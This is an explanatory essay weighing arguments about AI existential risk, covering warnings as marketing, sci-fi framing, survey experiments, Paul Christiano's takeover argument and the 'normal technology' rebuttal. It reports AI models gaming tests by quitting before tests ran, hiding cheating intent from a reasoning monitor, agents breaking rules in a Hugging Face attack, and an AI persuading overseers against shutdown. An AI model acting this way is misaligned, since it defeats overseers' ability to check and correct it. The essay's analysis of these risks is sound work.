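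These documents are good evidence that the warnings influenced the founders, but they don't show that AI would have developed much more slowly without them. Google already had the money, the chips and the researchers who went on to design the transformer. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes a stronger claim, that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

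### Warnings as advertising

When a company warns that its product is dangerous, it also implies that the product is powerful. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) describes the term AGI as an attempt to inspire awe that helps technology companies attract investment and public money while avoiding accountability. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the industry exploits a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines. Its main example is from 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A colleague, Evan Hubinger, put the chance above 10% within ten years. Prospect complains that few journalists asked how they had reached such conclusions.

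The commercial benefit is plausible but hard to measure. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether talk of extinction caused the investment boom. ChatGPT both impressed investors and worried researchers, which would explain why investment and warnings increased together.

Motives are even harder to establish. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* argues that the industry's alarmists want people to accept AI as inevitable, so that the only remaining question is how to build it. Altman's 2015 email fits this well. But in November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The Contrarian suggests that even a slowdown could help companies by giving them time to raise profits before selling shares to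 the public. If both racing ahead and slowing down count as marketing, the theory can't be tested against what companies do.

### "It's just science fiction"

The films also make the argument easy to dismiss. Defector calls the warnings laughable and jokes about an AI that hacks a smart refrigerator and tells it to eat its owner. Scientists sometimes invite this dismissal by citing the films themselves. In Global News' *Why the ‘godfather of AI’ says Industrial Revolution-style job changes loom* (2024), Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, repeats a remark he attributes to the director James Cameron that *The Terminator* was too optimistic because the humans had a chance.

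A claim about losing control of AI is no more or less likely to be true because it resembles a film. Writers described submarines and video calls long before engineers built them, but they also described time machines, which no one has built. A useful test is to remove dramatic elements, such as hatred of humanity or a robot army, and see whether the argument still works. Bostrom's argument does, because it requires only a capable system, a badly chosen goal and a failure to stop the system.

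Stories may also affect AI systems directly, since models learn from text that includes them. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on differing amounts of text about how AI behaves. The models chose harmful actions more often when trained on more text about badly behaved AI, while more text about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 9%. The models were small and were answering questions about imagined situations, but the result suggests that writers and AI companies have a practical reason to care which stories enter the training data.

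### Experiments on public attitudes

In 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied that people can care about both. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether people do care about both in three experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

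Researchers recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for a study whose plans they had registered in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society, such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. They then rated their concern about various risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. In every group, people were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction.

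The experiments had enough participants that they would probably have detected any large distraction effect. But reading a few headlines is very different from years of news coverage. The experiments also measured individual concern, which has no fixed limit, whereas parliamentary committees have limited time and research funders have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and treats the effect on institutions as an open question. Events in 2026 don't fit a simple distraction effect on institutions either. The Contrarian dislikes the talk of doom but concedes that this talk got more lawmakers to discuss regulation seriously.

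*Scary Robots* (2019), by Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal, reports a survey of 1,078 people in Britain. About a quarter described robots when asked to explain AI. Only two of eight common visions of the future with AI, four hopeful and four fearful, made people more excited than concerned. The results show that ideas familiar from films are widespread, but they don't establish that the ideas came from films.

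Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018) found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. By contrast, S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues (2016) surveyed 379 older Americans and found that those who could recall more robots from films were less anxious about robots, perhaps because many film robots are likeable. Both results are correlations, and people choose which films to watch. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that science fiction makes people afraid of AI.

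### Christiano's and Hinton's warnings

In Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a takeover, as he defines it, AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and people who want to stop them are as powerless as one person facing the US military (Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

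Christiano's argument has nothing to do with a machine waking up. It starts from how companies train their models:

1. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.
2. Some of that behaviour is cheating, because graders can't check everything.
3. Penalising the cheating that graders catch also rewards cheating that they miss.
4. As models become more capable, they find more ways to raise their scores, and removing human interference may become one of them.

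Experiments support the first three steps. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks. It learned to cheat, for example by making a program quit before the tests could run. A second model caught 95% of the cheating when it read the first model's written reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions. When the researchers then penalised the first model for reasoning about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped writing down that it intended to.

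The fourth step is an extrapolation. Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would, but he says the agents did not see people as obstacles or aim for a complete takeover. Those are the most important parts of the story, so the attack is good evidence that agents will break rules for a score but much weaker evidence that they will try to take over.

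Christiano also expects AI research to accelerate soon. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he compares it with mathematics, where he thinks AI achieved more in October than people had in the previous decade. Machine learning is messier and needs more computing power for experiments, but companies are also investing far more in automating it. According to Infobae, he puts the chance of sustained acceleration at about two thirds, up from a half two months earlier. He also says three METR researchers reached a similar conclusion from private data at Anthropic, which outsiders can't check because the researchers couldn't publish it.

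Paul Christiano's estimates of the chance of an AI takeover depend on what people do. If companies built AI by the fastest and easiest route, he thinks the chance would be about 50%. In September he had estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three. He describes all such numbers as subjective opinions. He is also cautious about solutions, including his own. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he puts the chance that his research centre's approach will succeed closer to 10% than to 50%.

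Hinton, who introduced the lectures, gives a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. That autumn, he said Congress had "maybe a year" to act. His authority is a good reason to examine the argument, but his percentage is also a judgement, not separate evidence about what training produces.

### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the main alternative to stories of losing control in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform society, but over decades. They argue that a new method affects the world only after someone builds a product with it, people learn to use the product, and organisations change how they work, and that each stage takes time however good the method is.

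Their evidence comes mostly from history and data on adoption. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. A tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because it relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

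Narayanan has since pointed to programming, where AI adoption has been fastest. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he said that AI now writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He divides the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something a person is accountable for. AI has reduced the time spent on coding, and the other two parts have expanded to fill it.

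This is persuasive about jobs, but the loss-of-control argument doesn't require hospitals or law firms to adopt AI. In *AI 2027*, the dangerous systems work inside the company that made them, where no customer or regulator slows them down. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits. The Hugging Face attack also poses a difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI and not while companies develop it, because the attack happened during a test.

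The newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* argues that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that doing so doesn't look especially hard. Banks manage dishonest employees in a similar way, by limiting access, keeping records and requiring two signatures. The newsletter also argues that self-improvement wouldn't remove obstacles outside the system, such as slow experiments and limited access to the physical world.

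OpenAI contained the July attack, which suggests that such controls can work. But it failed to prevent the attack, and the agents involved were far less capable than the systems Christiano worries about. Controls are likely to work as long as the people and programs doing the checking understand what they are checking. In *AI 2027*, they fail when Agent-3 can no longer understand Agent-4. Christiano expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow, so the two sides could make progress by measuring how well weaker monitors catch stronger models.

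### The comparison with a conspiracy theory

In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (2025), an essay for MIT Technology Review, Will Douglas Heaven compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. He does so because AGI's meaning is flexible, its believers move the predicted date when a prediction fails, and they think they see a truth that others miss. He relies on the history of the movement and on interviews, not on tests of what AI systems can do.

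Heaven's description fits some of the behaviour in this field. Companies have announced AGI without defining it, and Heaven is right to be suspicious of claims that can't be proved wrong. But believers in AGI also made testable predictions that many critics expected to fail. Within about a year of Heaven's essay, AI systems had proved famous theorems and learned unfamiliar games. Those results show that part of the belief in AGI can be tested against evidence, though they don't show that AI will escape human control.

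Narayanan and Kapoor's own view can be tested in the same way, because they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Persuasion matters especially here, because an AI that could talk its overseers out of shutting it down would have much less need to escape by hacking.
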